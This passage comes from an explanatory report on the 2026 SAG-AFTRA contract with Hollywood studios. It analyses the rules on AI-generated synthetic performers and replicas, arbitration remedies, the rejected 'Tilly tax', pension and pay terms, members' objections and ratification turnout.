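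The union's own wording is softer. In its summary, producers agree that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings significant additional value. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes the same phrase from the union's May announcement of the terms. Some outlets kept the phrase, including TheWrap in *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

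A statement of intention is not a promise, and the difference could decide a case. A studio could argue that it had no intention of using synthetics when the agreement was signed, but that the technology and its plans had changed by 2028. It could add that the parties knew how to write a firm promise, because in the same passage they agreed that human performers "will continue" to do the covered work.

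The union has the better argument, based on the summary's wording. The summary lists the statement among several "additional protections" to which producers commit. It also says that producers "must demonstrate" the added value over a replica, which is worded as an obligation and puts the burden of proof on them. It then allows the union to go to arbitration if a producer violates "any of the foregoing", a remedy that would make little sense if the statement were not binding. An arbitrator could also apply the stated intention to each production, because a studio that puts a synthetic performer in a human role with no good reason plainly intends to do so at that moment.

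Still, the softer wording gives studios an argument they would not have had with "will not." The union wrote its summary for voters, but an arbitrator would have to apply the contract itself.

Union leaders have not claimed that the rule bans synthetic performers. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's negotiator, told AFP in the interview that TAG24 published that it falls short of "a complete prohibition" but is "a very strong disincentive". In a statement quoted in Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify AMPTP Agreement; Deal Runs Through June 2030*, he said the rules would keep synthetics "the exception". The employers' law firm Jackson Lewis is more restrained and describes "a bargaining process" that applies when a producer wants to use a synthetic performer. That description is accurate but leaves out the test that the producer has to meet.

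### What an arbitrator can order

The 2023 clause on generative AI limited remedies to "monetary damages" and gave no guidance on the amount. The obvious measure was the wage a human would have earned in the role. By that measure, a producer that ignored the rules and lost the dispute would have paid about as much as if it had followed them and hired someone.

Under the 2026 agreement, the union may seek damages that "will not necessarily be limited to" the wage an actor would have been paid. This is an improvement, because breaking the rules can now cost more than hiring an actor. But the summary gives no minimum, formula or multiple, and the words "not necessarily" still allow an arbitrator to award only that wage.

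An arbitrator could reasonably add the pension and health contributions and the residuals that a human performance would have generated. Awarding much more would be harder, because arbitrators in US labour disputes generally try to compensate for a loss and are reluctant to punish. The loss here is difficult to determine, since no particular actor had the part and lost it. The summary also does not specify who would receive the money. According to TheWrap, the studios rejected an idea under which a producer using a synthetic would have paid into a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role.

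Arbitrators can probably still award only money, because the summary mentions no change to that limit and the new sentence on remedies is about damages. If so, an arbitrator who finds against a producer cannot stop the filming, order the producer to cast a human, or have the synthetic performer cut from the finished film.

A producer that breaches the schedule by filming before the talks have ended would also owe damages, but the union could not use arbitration to make it wait. A studio willing to pay an unknown sum can therefore use a synthetic performer whether or not it meets the test.

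### Prompts that name a performer

Some generated faces fall between a synthetic and a replica. For example, a user might ask an image generator for a shopkeeper with a particular star's eyes. The face as a whole may look like nobody, even though the eyes are recognisable.

The 2023 memorandum has a rule for this, and the extracts from the 2026 summary list no change to it. The producer must get the star's consent and bargain with them if four things are true:

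- The producer set out to create a synthetic with a recognisable feature of a specific performer, and did so.
- The feature is the eyes, nose, mouth or ears.
- The prompt named the performer.
- The prompt also named the feature.

If the producer combines one actor's eyes with another's mouth, it needs a deal with both. This rule has the same First Amendment exception as the rule for independently created replicas, so a producer might not need consent for a parody, for example.

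The rule is easy to avoid. A user could describe the star's eyes in detail without naming the star, upload a photograph, or ask for someone who "looks like" the star without naming a feature. Hair, build and the way a person walks are not on the rule's list of features. The rule also does not cover a system that reproduces a feature from its training data without being asked to. Evidence of a violation would be in the producer's own records, which the performer is unlikely to see.

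The clause could also cause a problem when a producer complies with it. Under the 2023 wording, once the producer has to deal with the performer, the section on generative AI requires "no additional discussion with the Union, consideration or remuneration". This made some sense in 2023, since a real person had taken over the bargaining. If the sentence remains unchanged, a producer might now argue that it also removes the need to go through the 2026 schedule. The clause sets no minimum price for a deal with the performer, so the producer could then pay one actor a small sum for the use of their ears, put the actor's name in the prompt and skip the talks with the union about a role that another actor might have played.

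The union could reply that the sentence only prevents a producer from having to pay twice for the same face, while the newer commitments concern the loss of a human role. On that reading, the person whose ears were used cannot waive those commitments for the actor who would have played the shopkeeper. This seems more sensible, but the 2023 wording does not require it.

### The shopkeeper, from notice to award

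In the example of the shopkeeper with ten lines, a studio plans to film the scene on 12 October 2026 and wants to generate the character completely. The director expects to keep rewriting the dialogue until the last week of editing, and a synthetic could speak new lines at any time. The figure is a synthetic in a human role because no actor has recorded the voice and no viewer would recognise the face.

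If the process takes about a month, the studio has to notify the union by around 10 September. The union will presumably ask for the script pages and the reason for the choice.

A synthetic performer would let the studio rewrite lines without calling an actor back. That freedom might well make the film better, so it is a stronger reason than saving money. But the studio also has to explain why it can't hire an actor, film the scene and use a digital replica of the actor for later changes, since a replica can speak new lines just as easily. The difference is that a synthetic performer can't object to the changes, while the actor may have to consent to them and may be owed more money.

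The case would depend on whether not having to ask an actor counts as value to the film. A studio could say that an actor's refusal might keep the film from getting its best version of the scene. The union would answer that every synthetic has this advantage, so a test that accepted it would exclude none of them. The union's answer is stronger, and the studio should fail the test unless it has another reason.

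The talks can end in three ways. First, the studio may agree to hire an actor for the day. This would cost about $1,565 at the minimum rate of $1,283 plus 22% for pension and health contributions, and the studio would owe residuals later. Second, the union may accept a payment and let the studio go ahead. The contract doesn't set the amount, which could be more or less than the wage.

If the union and the studio do not agree, the studio can still film the scene as planned. According to the summary, the union has a right to arbitrate but no veto. At the hearing, the studio would have to show that the synthetic performer adds value over both a live actor and a digital replica.

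If the arbitrator finds that the studio has not done so, an award of the lost wage and contributions would be about $1,565, the same as the cost of hiring someone at the start. The arbitrator could add an estimate of the lost residuals, or award more because the studio knowingly failed the test. Ten times the wage would be $12,830, though the summary gives no basis for that figure or any other. If the arbitrator can still award only money, the generated shopkeeper stays in the film whatever the amount.

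The studio might also not tell the union and hope that nobody notices. This would simplify the union's legal case, because failing to give notice would be a breach even if the synthetic did bring significant value. But the union would first have to find out that the shopkeeper was not an actor, and few viewers would wonder about an unfamiliar face with ten lines.

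## Why the union's leaders and the studios accepted these terms

Before the talks began, the union's leaders were discussing a simpler rule for synthetic performers than the one they eventually accepted. A studio that generated a shopkeeper, for example, would have paid roughly what a human actor would have earned in the part, and would not have had to show that using a synthetic performer improved the film.

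### The Tilly tax

In January 2026, at the technology trade show CES, Crabtree-Ireland raised the idea of contractual payments that would make a synthetic performer as expensive as a real one. If the two cost the same, he said, producers are "going to choose a human every time". The A.V. Club, which reported his remarks, said he had wanted more protection on AI than the union won in 2023.

Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers* (2026), which quoted a report in the trade paper Variety, described a royalty that studios would pay into a union fund. The money would have gone to performers collectively. People in the industry called the royalty the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood.

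SAG-AFTRA already had two contracts that require payment for the use of synthetic performers or voices, according to The A.V. Club. Under its commercials contract, anyone who casts a synthetic performer instead of a human owes 1.5 times the session fee, plus benefit contributions and other costs. Its deal with record labels requires royalties even when a song uses a synthetic voice. If the commercials formula had applied to films at the 2026 day rate, a studio would have paid about $1,925 before contributions for one day of a synthetic performer, compared with $1,283 for a human.

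It makes sense to charge more than the wage because a studio that replaces an actor also saves on travel, costume fittings and waiting time. If the fee only matched the wage, a synthetic performer would still be cheaper in many cases, and Crabtree-Ireland's prediction depends on the total costs being equal.

The tax also had a drawback for actors, because it would have let any studio willing to pay use as many synthetic performers as it liked without giving a reason. The union would have collected money for each lost job, but the actors who might have played those parts would have depended on whatever the fund paid out.

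It is unclear how far the idea of a "Tilly tax" on AI film characters got in the negotiations. In late March, Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*, treated it as part of the talks and quoted Crabtree-Ireland telling a labour summit in Washington, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans." The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026) described equal pay for AI performances as the union's main demand. TheWrap wrote only that people had expected the union to propose the payment. Two studio sources told it that the payment was a nonstarter for the AMPTP.

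Instead of the tax, the union got the test of significant additional value, the bargaining schedule and the right to seek larger damages. The union believes these will discourage studios from using synthetic performers in much the same way as the fee discourages advertisers. It can still ask for a fee each time a studio wants to use one, and could routinely ask for a full day's wage. But it would have to win that payment case by case, whereas the tax would have applied automatically.

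### The studios' case

The two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios refused the tax because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. No studio had used them enough to know what they would cost, which parts they would suit or how much work they would take from actors. A fee set without that knowledge might be far too high for some uses.

A fee would also be hard to remove, because terms carry over from one contract to the next, and a fee the studios accepted in 2026 would be the starting point in 2030. This helps explain why the studios were reluctant to write rules for untested technology, a reluctance that had contributed to the 2023 strike. The arrangement they accepted let them wait for an actual project before discussing money.

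The union had a fair answer to this. A tax on synthetics costs studios nothing if they have no plans to use them. The studios also accepted rules on synthetics in 2023 and stricter ones in 2026. Lack of experience is therefore a better argument against setting a fixed price than against having any rule.

The word "hypothetical" applies only to synthetic performers, since studios were already working with generative AI in other ways. According to the Variety report quoted by Slashdot, user-made videos of Leia, from *Star Wars*, and Elsa, from *Frozen*, would soon appear on Disney's streaming service. In June 2026, Hot Set's *Lionsgate Expands Runway AI Deal As DGA Secures New Director Protections* reported that the studio Lionsgate was extending its agreement with Runway, which makes AI video tools. Neither example shows a studio casting a synthetic performer in an actor's place, but they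 suggest that the studios wanted freedom to experiment and had practical reasons to avoid a broad restriction.

Studios also fear losing ground to AI companies that have no contract with the union, a concern Crabtree-Ireland accepted as legitimate in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. He was explaining why the union did not get a ban, but the same fear applies to a tax. A company outside the contract could generate a whole cast and pay nothing to the fund, while a studio making a similar film would pay for every role.

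The AMPTP said little about AI in public in 2026. Its statement on the ratification, quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, listed improvements in wages, benefits, streaming residuals and "performer protections", but did not mention AI by name. The AMPTP also praised the union's "genuine commitment to partnership" and said the actors' and writers' deals showed what was possible when the industry worked toward "practical solutions".

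The AMPTP had been much more combative during the 2023 strike, when it accused the union of distorting the facts. Even then, it said it agreed that using a performer's likeness to generate a new performance requires consent and compensation. The two sides had therefore settled the basic principle on replicas well before 2026. That probably made the later fixes easier for the studios to accept, since most of them only stopped producers from avoiding obligations the studios had already acknowledged.

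The studios most wanted a longer period without strikes in 2026. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reported that the AMPTP had made "labor peace" its top priority in all its union negotiations that year. Before the talks opened, Astin told the Associated Press that the studios were "sending signals of wanting stability, of wanting to work as partners".

The AMPTP's statements are consistent with this account. After reaching a deal with the writers in April, it said it was working toward agreements that support "long-term industry stability" (OPB, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*, 2026). When the directors ratified their contract, completing the year's negotiations, the AMPTP again spoke of "greater stability across the entertainment business" and of the trust the two sides had built.

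A strike stops filming at all the major studios at once. By comparison, a rule on synthetics that might rarely apply was a small concession. The union did not make the studios choose between a strike and a fixed tax on synthetics, which would have been a larger concession but probably still cheaper than a strike unless synthetics became common.

### The union leaders' case

According to The Week, Crabtree-Ireland had made clear that he would not agree to any deal unless the studios made more concessions on AI. He and Astin then had to persuade members that the concessions they had won were enough, even though the studios could still use synthetic performers.

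Crabtree-Ireland's main argument was that the union could not have won a useful ban. He told the podcast that a complete ban would be unenforceable against AI companies the union doesn't bargain with. Taken literally, this argument would also apply to the union's minimum wages, which don't bind those companies either, yet nobody regards that as a reason to give them up. The union could have enforced a ban against the studios that signed it.

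The argument against a ban is stronger if it is about jobs. A ban would have applied only to the companies that employ the union's members. If audiences liked films with synthetic casts, those companies would lose business to rivals that hire no actors, and members would lose work. The studios would also have fought a ban harder than they fought the tax, and the union would probably have had to strike to get one.

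Crabtree-Ireland compared the result to a door that had been wide open and was now open only a crack, with a doorstop against it. He put the bargaining period at about 26 days and said that a studio that goes ahead without an agreement faces potentially unlimited damages. His description of the damages is generous, because the deal allows an award above an actor's wage but does not guarantee one.

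The leaders' case for the replica terms rests on the number of fixes to the rules. No single fix would have been worth a strike, but together they leave studios fewer cheap ways to use an actor's likeness. These gains are hard to explain to members because their value lies in preventing disputes.

Astin told SAG-AFTRA's magazine that the studios "were going to have to provide sound reasons" for rejecting the union's proposals. This approach to the talks suited restrictions on selling replicas better than a ban, because a studio can easily give reasons for rejecting a ban but would find it harder to explain why it should be free to sell a performer's replica to a buyer that has accepted no obligations.

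The leaders prefer replicas to synthetics because of a principle Crabtree-Ireland set out on the podcast, that performers should control the terms on which AI uses their face, voice, body or performance. The union treats a replica as an extension of the performer and its work as the performer's work. Astin likewise told the Los Angeles Times that replicas come from "human beings who have compensation and other protections available to them". He called the requirement to bargain over anything else "a pretty high bar".

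This also makes sense for the union's finances. Paid replica work normally brings in pension and health contributions, but a synthetic brings in none unless the union negotiates them. Replacing many actors with synthetics would therefore weaken the pension and health plans more than replacing them with replicas would.

The preference is less useful to performers who have no replica work. A film that uses one actor's replica for several days may need fewer actors on set, and using the replica doesn't help someone trying to get a first part. The leaders argue that a paid person who can refuse is better than no person at all. That is true, but members could still have fewer jobs to share. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that he understood members' fear of losing work, but said companies also face uncertainty, which he expects to deter them.

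Both sides could also benefit from leaving the hardest questions for later. Ivy Kagen Bierman, who chairs the entertainment practice at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the process allows "continued discussion in real time on real projects" and helps prepare for more concrete terms in the next contract. The studios avoid fixing terms too early, and the union will learn from each negotiation over a synthetic what studios want to use them for and what they are willing to pay, which it did not know in 2026.

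The union's leaders do not rely on the contract alone. Crabtree-Ireland told the Washington summit that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, but he also called on Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, as Swezey reported. The bill would give people ownership of their voice and likeness, which they could enforce even against companies that have never signed a union contract.

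During the vote on the 2023 contract, someone circulated a fake video of him making false statements about the deal to persuade members to vote against it. He said on the podcast that Instagram took five days to remove the video, and that tens of thousands of people had seen it by then. No agreement with the studios could have helped, because neither the video's maker nor Instagram was a party to one.

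### Pay, pensions and the fourth year

Members were voting on much more than AI, including minimum pay, which rises by 3% each July from 2026 to 2029. The four rises compound to about 12.6% and take the day performer rate to roughly $1,400. The 2023 contract had raised minimums by 7%, 4% and 3.5%, or about 15.2% over three years. TheWrap described the new rises as a return to normal after the larger ones that followed the strike. If prices rise by more than 3% a year, minimum pay will lose value, and the union has no scheduled chance to renegotiate it until 2030.

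The leaders put more emphasis on pensions. The Screen Actors Guild and AFTRA kept separate pension plans after their merger, so a performer could earn a reasonable living from work split between the two plans and still not qualify for a pension from either. The plans are due to merge by 1 January 2028. Crabtree-Ireland says this will give pensions to nearly 1,000 members a year who would otherwise have missed out because their earnings were split.

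Benefits will also improve for many of those who already qualify. Crabtree-Ireland told the podcast that all active participants will earn benefits at the Screen Actors Guild plan's 2% rate, compared with an effective rate of about 0.75% in the AFTRA plan. If those rates apply to all of a performer's covered earnings, $50,000 of work in a year would add $1,000 to their annual pension instead of $375. The maximum pension will be $108,000 a year, up from $96,000 in the Screen Actors Guild plan.

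The highest earners will no longer be able to collect the maximum from both plans. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledged this loss and defended it as a choice in favour of the thousand members who would gain a pension. Other employers that pay into the plans must also agree to the merger.

The studios will add 1% to their contribution rate for the merged plan. Deadline's *SAG-AFTRA Board Approves 4-Year AMPTP Deal That Includes Merging Pension Funds* (2026) reported that the increase takes effect on the target date for the merger. If the merger is on time, the studios will pay the higher rate for the last two and a half years of the contract. Crabtree-Ireland said the increase would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars over time.

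Health contributions also rise by 1%. The Los Angeles Times reported that members would pay this, but TheWrap attributed it to the studios, which is more plausible because employers make the contributions that the contract sets. Members do bear some of the health plan's cost through a 1% annual rise in the earnings they need to qualify and a one-time increase in their quarterly premium.

Performers will get an average of 5% more in residuals when films and programmes move to streaming services. The studios will also pay more into a fund tied to streaming hits. When at least 20% of a service's subscribers watch a title, the studios will contribute 35% of the residuals owed to the title's actors, up from 25%. Smaller gains include a parental leave fund and the first coverage of choreographers under the contract.

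In return, the studios got their fourth year. They may have hoped for a longer deal, at least from the directors. A forum post by Ashley Renée Smith, *Christopher Nolan on the Stakes Ahead of 2026 Bargaining*, quoted Nolan, president of the directors' union, calling a proposed five-year deal "very, very unlikely" in an industry changing so fast.

SAG-AFTRA's magazine told members that the union agreed to the extra year only after the employers "made it worthwhile", but did not specify which gains it meant. Netflix Junkie's *SAG-AFTRA Leaders Defend Four-Year Contract Amid AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Crabtree-Ireland called the deal the right one and cited several of its benefits. His reported remarks also do not identify what the union received in exchange for the extra year.

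The pension money is the most likely reason the union accepted the extra year. Deadline's labour sources described a "sizable" contribution from the studios to the actors' pension fund, and Deadline compared it with the writers' deal, in which the writers' union accepted a longer contract along with a multi-million-dollar contribution to its health plan. The 3% pay rises are an unlikely reason, since they were no better than usual.

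The AI terms may have been part of the exchange, but neither side has said so. The extra year delays the union's next chance to strike over synthetics until 2030, and some members thought that was too long to wait.

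## The objections of members who opposed the agreement

Chuck Slavin, a background actor and former board member of the union's New England local, opposed the deal because of its AI terms. He said in the Los Angeles Times that the contract "normalizes" AI replicas and synthetic performers when it should have drawn "a firm line" to protect human performers and their jobs. Slavin ran against Astin for the union presidency in 2025. Astin won with nearly 80% of the vote, according to Backstage's *SAG-AFTRA President Sean Astin on Negotiations, AI + Uncertain Times*.

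Fortune (2023) reported that AI had already become the main source of dissent during the vote on the 2023 contract. The 2026 agreement keeps the framework those critics objected to, so much of the detailed argument against it comes from members who opposed the earlier deal.

### A firm line

Justine Bateman, a director and former actor, advised the union on AI in 2023. That year, the writers and the directors won contract language defining members of their professions as human. Bateman told the radio station KCRW that she had advised the union to get the same for actors, so that only a human could play a human character (Chiriguayo, *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*). Under that rule, a studio could still have generated a non-human character, such as a talking badger, but not a human one, and nobody would have had to argue about "significant additional value".

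The union answered this objection in its *FAQs on AI*, which replies to members' questions about the 2023 deal. It said that actors do different work from writers and directors, and that it had chosen to concentrate on consent. That doesn't explain why actors couldn't have had both the definition and the consent rules. The 2026 agreement partly addresses the objection with its principle favouring human performances. The parties also renamed "synthetic performers" as "synthetics", so the contract no longer applies the word "performer" to software-generated figures.

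Requiring consent also does little for actors whom nobody would recognise. Melissa Medína, a voice actor who used to work in technology, told The New Republic in 2023 that AI tools blend many people's faces into new ones, and that the performers most affected are those without recognisable features. They lose work to the blended faces but have no claim to them. Rules about copying mainly protect people whom an audience can identify, but reserving human roles for humans would protect these performers too.

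FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* described a contingent of actors who would see anything short of a ban on AI as a failure by their union. In *Vote NO on the SAG-AFTRA tentative agreement*, Jian and Wells (2026) urged members to reject the deal and strike. Writing for the World Socialist Web Site, which is not a faction of the union, they complained that the writers' and actors' contracts both "normalize AI usage under regulated conditions". They do not oppose the technology itself, and would like workers to own it collectively and use it to shorten the working day.

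The leaders' main reply, that a ban would not bind rival companies outside the contract, dates from 2023, when they also made two others. Crabtree-Ireland told KCRW that nobody had been able to stop the printing press or the atom bomb, and that the union should use its power to steer how studios adopt AI. But Slavin and Bateman wanted to limit where one group of employers could use AI, not to stop the invention itself. Unions commonly bargain over limits of this kind.

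The other reply is that US labour law lets a union strike over only some bargaining topics. A union can strike over "mandatory" topics, such as wages, hours and working conditions, but not over "permissive" ones, which the parties discuss only if both agree to. According to the union's FAQs, AI falls partly into each category, and the boundary is unclear. This is a good argument against demanding that studios give up AI altogether, since much of what they do with it doesn't directly affect actors. It is weaker against Bateman's proposal, because whether a studio hires a person to play a shopkeeper plainly affects that person's wages, and the studios have now bargained over the question twice.

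Whether the agreement "normalizes" AI depends on which kind of AI performer Slavin meant. Studios had started on replicas well before the union had any rules for them. According to the FAQs, producers were already making scans a condition of employment before the 2023 contract, though less openly. Some put permission to use an actor's "simulated likeness and voice" in the fine print. The union maintained that such clauses were void, but it had no arbitration decision confirming this. The contract gave actors the right to notice and a separate signature for a practice that already existed.

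Slavin's charge is stronger on synthetics. The union and the studios wrote a procedure for using them before studios had begun to do so, and a studio that follows it can say it is using a synthetic in the way the union agreed. The union answered in the FAQs that without any rule, companies would have been free to replace actors with synthetics. Both points can be true, because the procedure restricts studios more than having no rule would, but also gives them a justification for using synthetics that they would not have under a ban.

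The two sides disagree mainly about whether the union could have won a ban. Winning one would probably have required a strike, which ordinarily needs the support of 75% of the affected members who vote on it. In June 2026, fewer than 9% of the members who voted rejected the agreement, which contained no ban. Some who voted for it might have preferred a ban, but there is little sign that three-quarters would have gone on strike to get one.

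### Consent when work is scarce

Satu Runa, a Los Angeles actor and director, told The New Republic that under the 2023 deal, producers could require actors to agree to a replica to get the part. Many actors would say yes in the moment, Runa said, "because there's such a power imbalance".

The union acknowledged in its FAQs that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't consent to the creation of a replica ("The short answer is yes"). It explained that producers have always been free to turn people down for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and that actors would at least now know about the scan in advance. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) also read the agreement as allowing such refusals.

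Crabtree-Ireland compared the choice to being asked to move abroad temporarily for a film. An actor who can't spend three months in another country loses the part, and few people would call that coercion. The comparison works for a single planned effect but less well for a replica that outlasts the job, because a studio that sends an actor abroad doesn't keep a copy of the actor afterwards.

He also pointed out that an actor's protection depends on when the producer asks for a replica. If the request comes after the actor has been engaged, the actor can refuse and must still be paid for the project. This helps when a director has a new idea halfway through filming. But a producer that already wants a replica can ask when hiring, and an actor who refuses then may lose the job. Even an actor under contract may worry about whether the same producer will hire them again.

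Members with little work face the most pressure to accept a scan. Jian and Wells wrote that fewer than 12% of members earn more than $26,470 a year, the amount needed to qualify for benefits. In 2023, The New Republic put the share who qualified for insurance at 14%. At the 2026 minimum rates, a principal performer reaches $26,470 after 21 days' work and an extra after 115. An actor who has worked 20 days by December and turns down a one-day job over a scan could lose a year's health cover as well as the $1,283 in pay.

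The 2026 agreement requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" when they ask a performer to consent to a scan. This requirement helps some performers more than others.

The new clause limits when a producer may ask an actor for a replica, but not what the producer may do if the actor refuses. For example, if a character falls from a roof, the producer has an obvious business reason to want a replica for the fall. If an actor being considered for the part refuses, the producer can still hire someone else, as before.

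An extra has more to gain. If a production scans all 200 people in a crowd just in case, an extra who lost the day's work for refusing would have a stronger complaint than under the 2023 rules. But the producer has to give its reason only if asked, and an extra who wants to be booked again may not ask. The sum at stake is only $231, too little for most people to take to arbitration unless the union brings a case for the whole crowd.

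Stars gain least from the clause because they could already refuse. It doesn't help any performer when a producer builds the replica from ordinary footage instead of a scan. The performer can still refuse the use of such a replica in scenes they never played, but a producer can ask for that consent in the hiring paperwork too, where the performer faces the same pressure to agree. Performers will presumably also face that pressure over AI dubbing, which they have a new right to refuse.

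Nicole Cyrille, a non-voting member of the 2023 negotiating committee, replied to critics like Runa that consent comes with pay. She added that producers must seek consent for each film or episode unless they have described a later use specifically enough, and that performers can file a grievance if a producer goes beyond what the performer agreed to. Her argument about pay is the strongest. A principal performer who signs reluctantly usually still earns a day's wage for each day of work the replica replaces, so the studio gains less from pressuring them to sign. But her argument doesn't hold for extras, who get nothing more when their replica appears as an extra in the same film and who are also the easiest to replace if they refuse.

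Runa doubted that the grievance system would work, predicting that the union would have more cases than it could handle. A performer who felt pressured into signing would also have a weak case, because the signature would meet the contract's requirement.

The contract deals with this problem best where it doesn't rely on what an actor agrees to at hiring. A studio generally can't collect consent for use in an unrelated film in the hiring paperwork, and it can't count replicas towards the required number of extras even if every extra has consented. In 2030 the union could try to extend the first rule so that producers could ask for consent to any replica only after hiring the performer. An actor could then refuse without losing the fee. Studios would object that they might cast a lead who then refused a replica they needed for a scene, but they could avoid most of these surprises by describing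 the scene at the audition without asking whether the actor would consent.

### A fourth year

Jian and Wells called the four-year term the "single most significant concession" in the agreement. They argued that the union had given up the threat of a strike during the years when studios would be replacing performers with AI and restructuring around lower labour costs. According to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, some members made the milder argument that the pace of change in AI made the longer term a mistake, and the union will not be able to strike over synthetics until 2030.

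The history of the 2023 agreement supports these objections. When the union wrote its FAQs, it was "not aware of any widespread plan" to use synthetic performers, but one, Tilly Norwood, appeared about nineteen months after members ratified the contract. The main definition in the replica rules, which assumed the performer's participation, also became outdated before the contract ended. That contract lasted less than 32 months because the strike delayed its start. The 2026 agreement is one and a half times as long, so its rules have more time to become outdated.

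Medína had warned of this in 2023, telling The New Republic that the union's attitude showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of how quickly A.I. improves" and that the result was "a hope and a prayer" instead of protection.

Some gaps in the 2023 rules, though, did not come from fast-changing technology. The union acknowledged in its FAQs that the contract had no specific language on storing replicas securely. It also told members that if they had consented to a use before a strike, the producer could go ahead with it during the strike. The 2026 agreement addresses both problems. The union had known about them from the start but had to wait for the next round of talks to address them. That delay is arguably a better reason to want frequent talks than Norwood is.

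The union can, however, raise new problems while the contract is running. If it asks, producers must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss generative AI. According to Jackson Lewis, a common theme of Hollywood's 2026 agreements is additional ways for unions and employers to address future AI developments. Each proposal to use a synthetic performer also starts its own negotiation, so the union can argue about a particular film without waiting until 2030.

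None of this lets the union reopen the terms. The Association of Talent Agents' extracts include no clause that would restart bargaining over AI early, for instance if studios began using synthetics in large numbers. The agreement does include a similar clause for another new business, the very short serials known as micro-dramas. If a studio starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for performers who negotiate their own deals, but the clause gives it no right to strike. The studios can agree to change the AI rules at any time, but the union has little leverage to make them do so until 2030.

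Crabtree-Ireland defended the four-year term in remarks quoted by Netflix Junkie, saying the union accepted it because the AI provisions "left us confident our members would be well cared for". He added that the longer term did not set a pattern for future contracts.

The fourth year may also allow the actors' and writers' unions to put pressure on the studios in the same summer, as they did in 2023, though the leaders didn't mention this in those remarks. The writers' new contract runs to 1 May 2030, according to their union, the WGA, and the actors' contract ends two months later. A three-year deal for the actors would have expired in June 2029, ten months before the writers' contract.

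That is some compensation, but only if a strike can still hurt the studios in 2030, and each improvement in AI makes it easier for them to keep producing without actors. The ban on using many replicas during a strike reduces that danger. The extracts describe no matching ban for synthetics, and this is the opponents' best argument. The parties have settled the principle for replicas, so a year's delay there mostly postpones fixes. But they have left the central test for synthetics undefined, and the union can't strike for a better one until the contract ends.

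### How many members voted no

The union's leaders could cite a much larger majority than in 2023. The 2023 figures come from SAG-AFTRA and the 2026 figures from TheWrap. Each side's share of all eligible members is its share of the vote multiplied by the turnout.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turnout | 38.15% | 19.25% |
| Yes, as a share of votes cast | 78.33% | 91.42% |
| No, as a share of votes cast | 21.67% | 8.58% |
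| Yes, as a share of eligible members | 29.9% | 17.6% |
| No, as a share of eligible members | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Eligible members who did not vote | 61.9% | 80.8% |

The 2026 agreement won a larger majority than the 2023 agreement, but far fewer members voted for it. Fewer than one in five eligible members voted yes, compared with almost one in three in 2023. As a share of eligible members, the yes vote fell by about two-fifths and the no vote by four-fifths.

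The agreement's passage did not depend on low turnout among members who had opposed the previous one. If the no vote had again reached 8.3% of eligible members and the yes vote had stayed the same, the agreement would still have passed with about 68%. For it to fail, roughly one in five of the members who did not vote would have had to vote no.

It is harder to know what the non-voters thought. Some may have been content, and some may have assumed that the result was certain or that voting no would achieve nothing. The 2023 vote is also an unusual point of comparison, because it followed a 118-day strike that had affected every working actor. Cyrille, citing internal union data, told The New Republic that turnout that year was well above that of other recent contract votes. The fall in 2026 may therefore be partly a return to normal. Writers vote at a much higher rate. More than three-quarters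 of them took part in their own 2023 ratification, and 99% of those voted yes. But their union is less than a thirteenth the size of SAG-AFTRA, and its members' work is much less varied.

Members voted on the contract as a whole, so those who disliked the rules on synthetics but wanted the pension and the pay rise could not vote on them separately. Some of the opposition was unrelated to AI. The national board approved the deal with 89% in favour, and the dissent reported from that meeting concerned the merger of the two pension plans. Peter Antico, a former candidate for secretary-treasurer who led the campaign against the merger, called it a "recipe for disaster".

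Critics of the pension merger feared that the Screen Actors Guild plan would end up bailing out the AFTRA plan. They also remembered that the union's two health plans had merged in 2017 and that members' benefits were cut significantly a few years later. Union leaders replied that the cases were different and that actuarial projections showed the merged pension plan would be stable. The vote totals don't show how many of the 1.7% who voted no did so over pensions and how many over AI.

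The turnout also reflects who belongs to the union. If Jian and Wells are right that fewer than 12% of members earn enough for benefits, then many of the 19.25% who voted probably earn little from acting. Most of those who didn't vote probably rarely work under this contract. They had less reason than a series regular to study an 18-page summary of it, though they may be in the weakest position to refuse a scan when they do get a job.

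## Will the test keep AI-generated performers rare?

The union's leaders predict that the new test, backed by arbitration, will limit AI performers to "a handful of edge cases", in the words of *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Critics within the union expect it to constrain studios very little. The contract had been in force for only five months by early December 2026, so both predictions are still based mainly on what a producer would gain or lose by using a synthetic performer.

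### What a producer has to weigh

Delay is the most predictable drawback. TheWrap pointed out that a producer has to allow about a month for the process when booking soundstages, locations, film-makers and performers. A director who thinks of a new character halfway through a shoot could cast a human actor within days. The delay matters much less if the producer plans ahead. A generated character never has to be on set, so a studio that decides to use one at the script stage can hold the talks while it builds the sets.

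The producer also has to show that the synthetic performer adds something that neither an actor nor a replica could. Danger is becoming a weaker reason to use one, because AI can also make a scene safe for a real actor. Hindustan Times' *Hollywood is entering its AI era* reported that Jon Erwin, the director of *Young Washington*, used AI to add a raging torrent to a 50-foot trench, which spared the cast a risky stunt. The producer has a better case when the character is artificial in the story, but most scripts have no such character.

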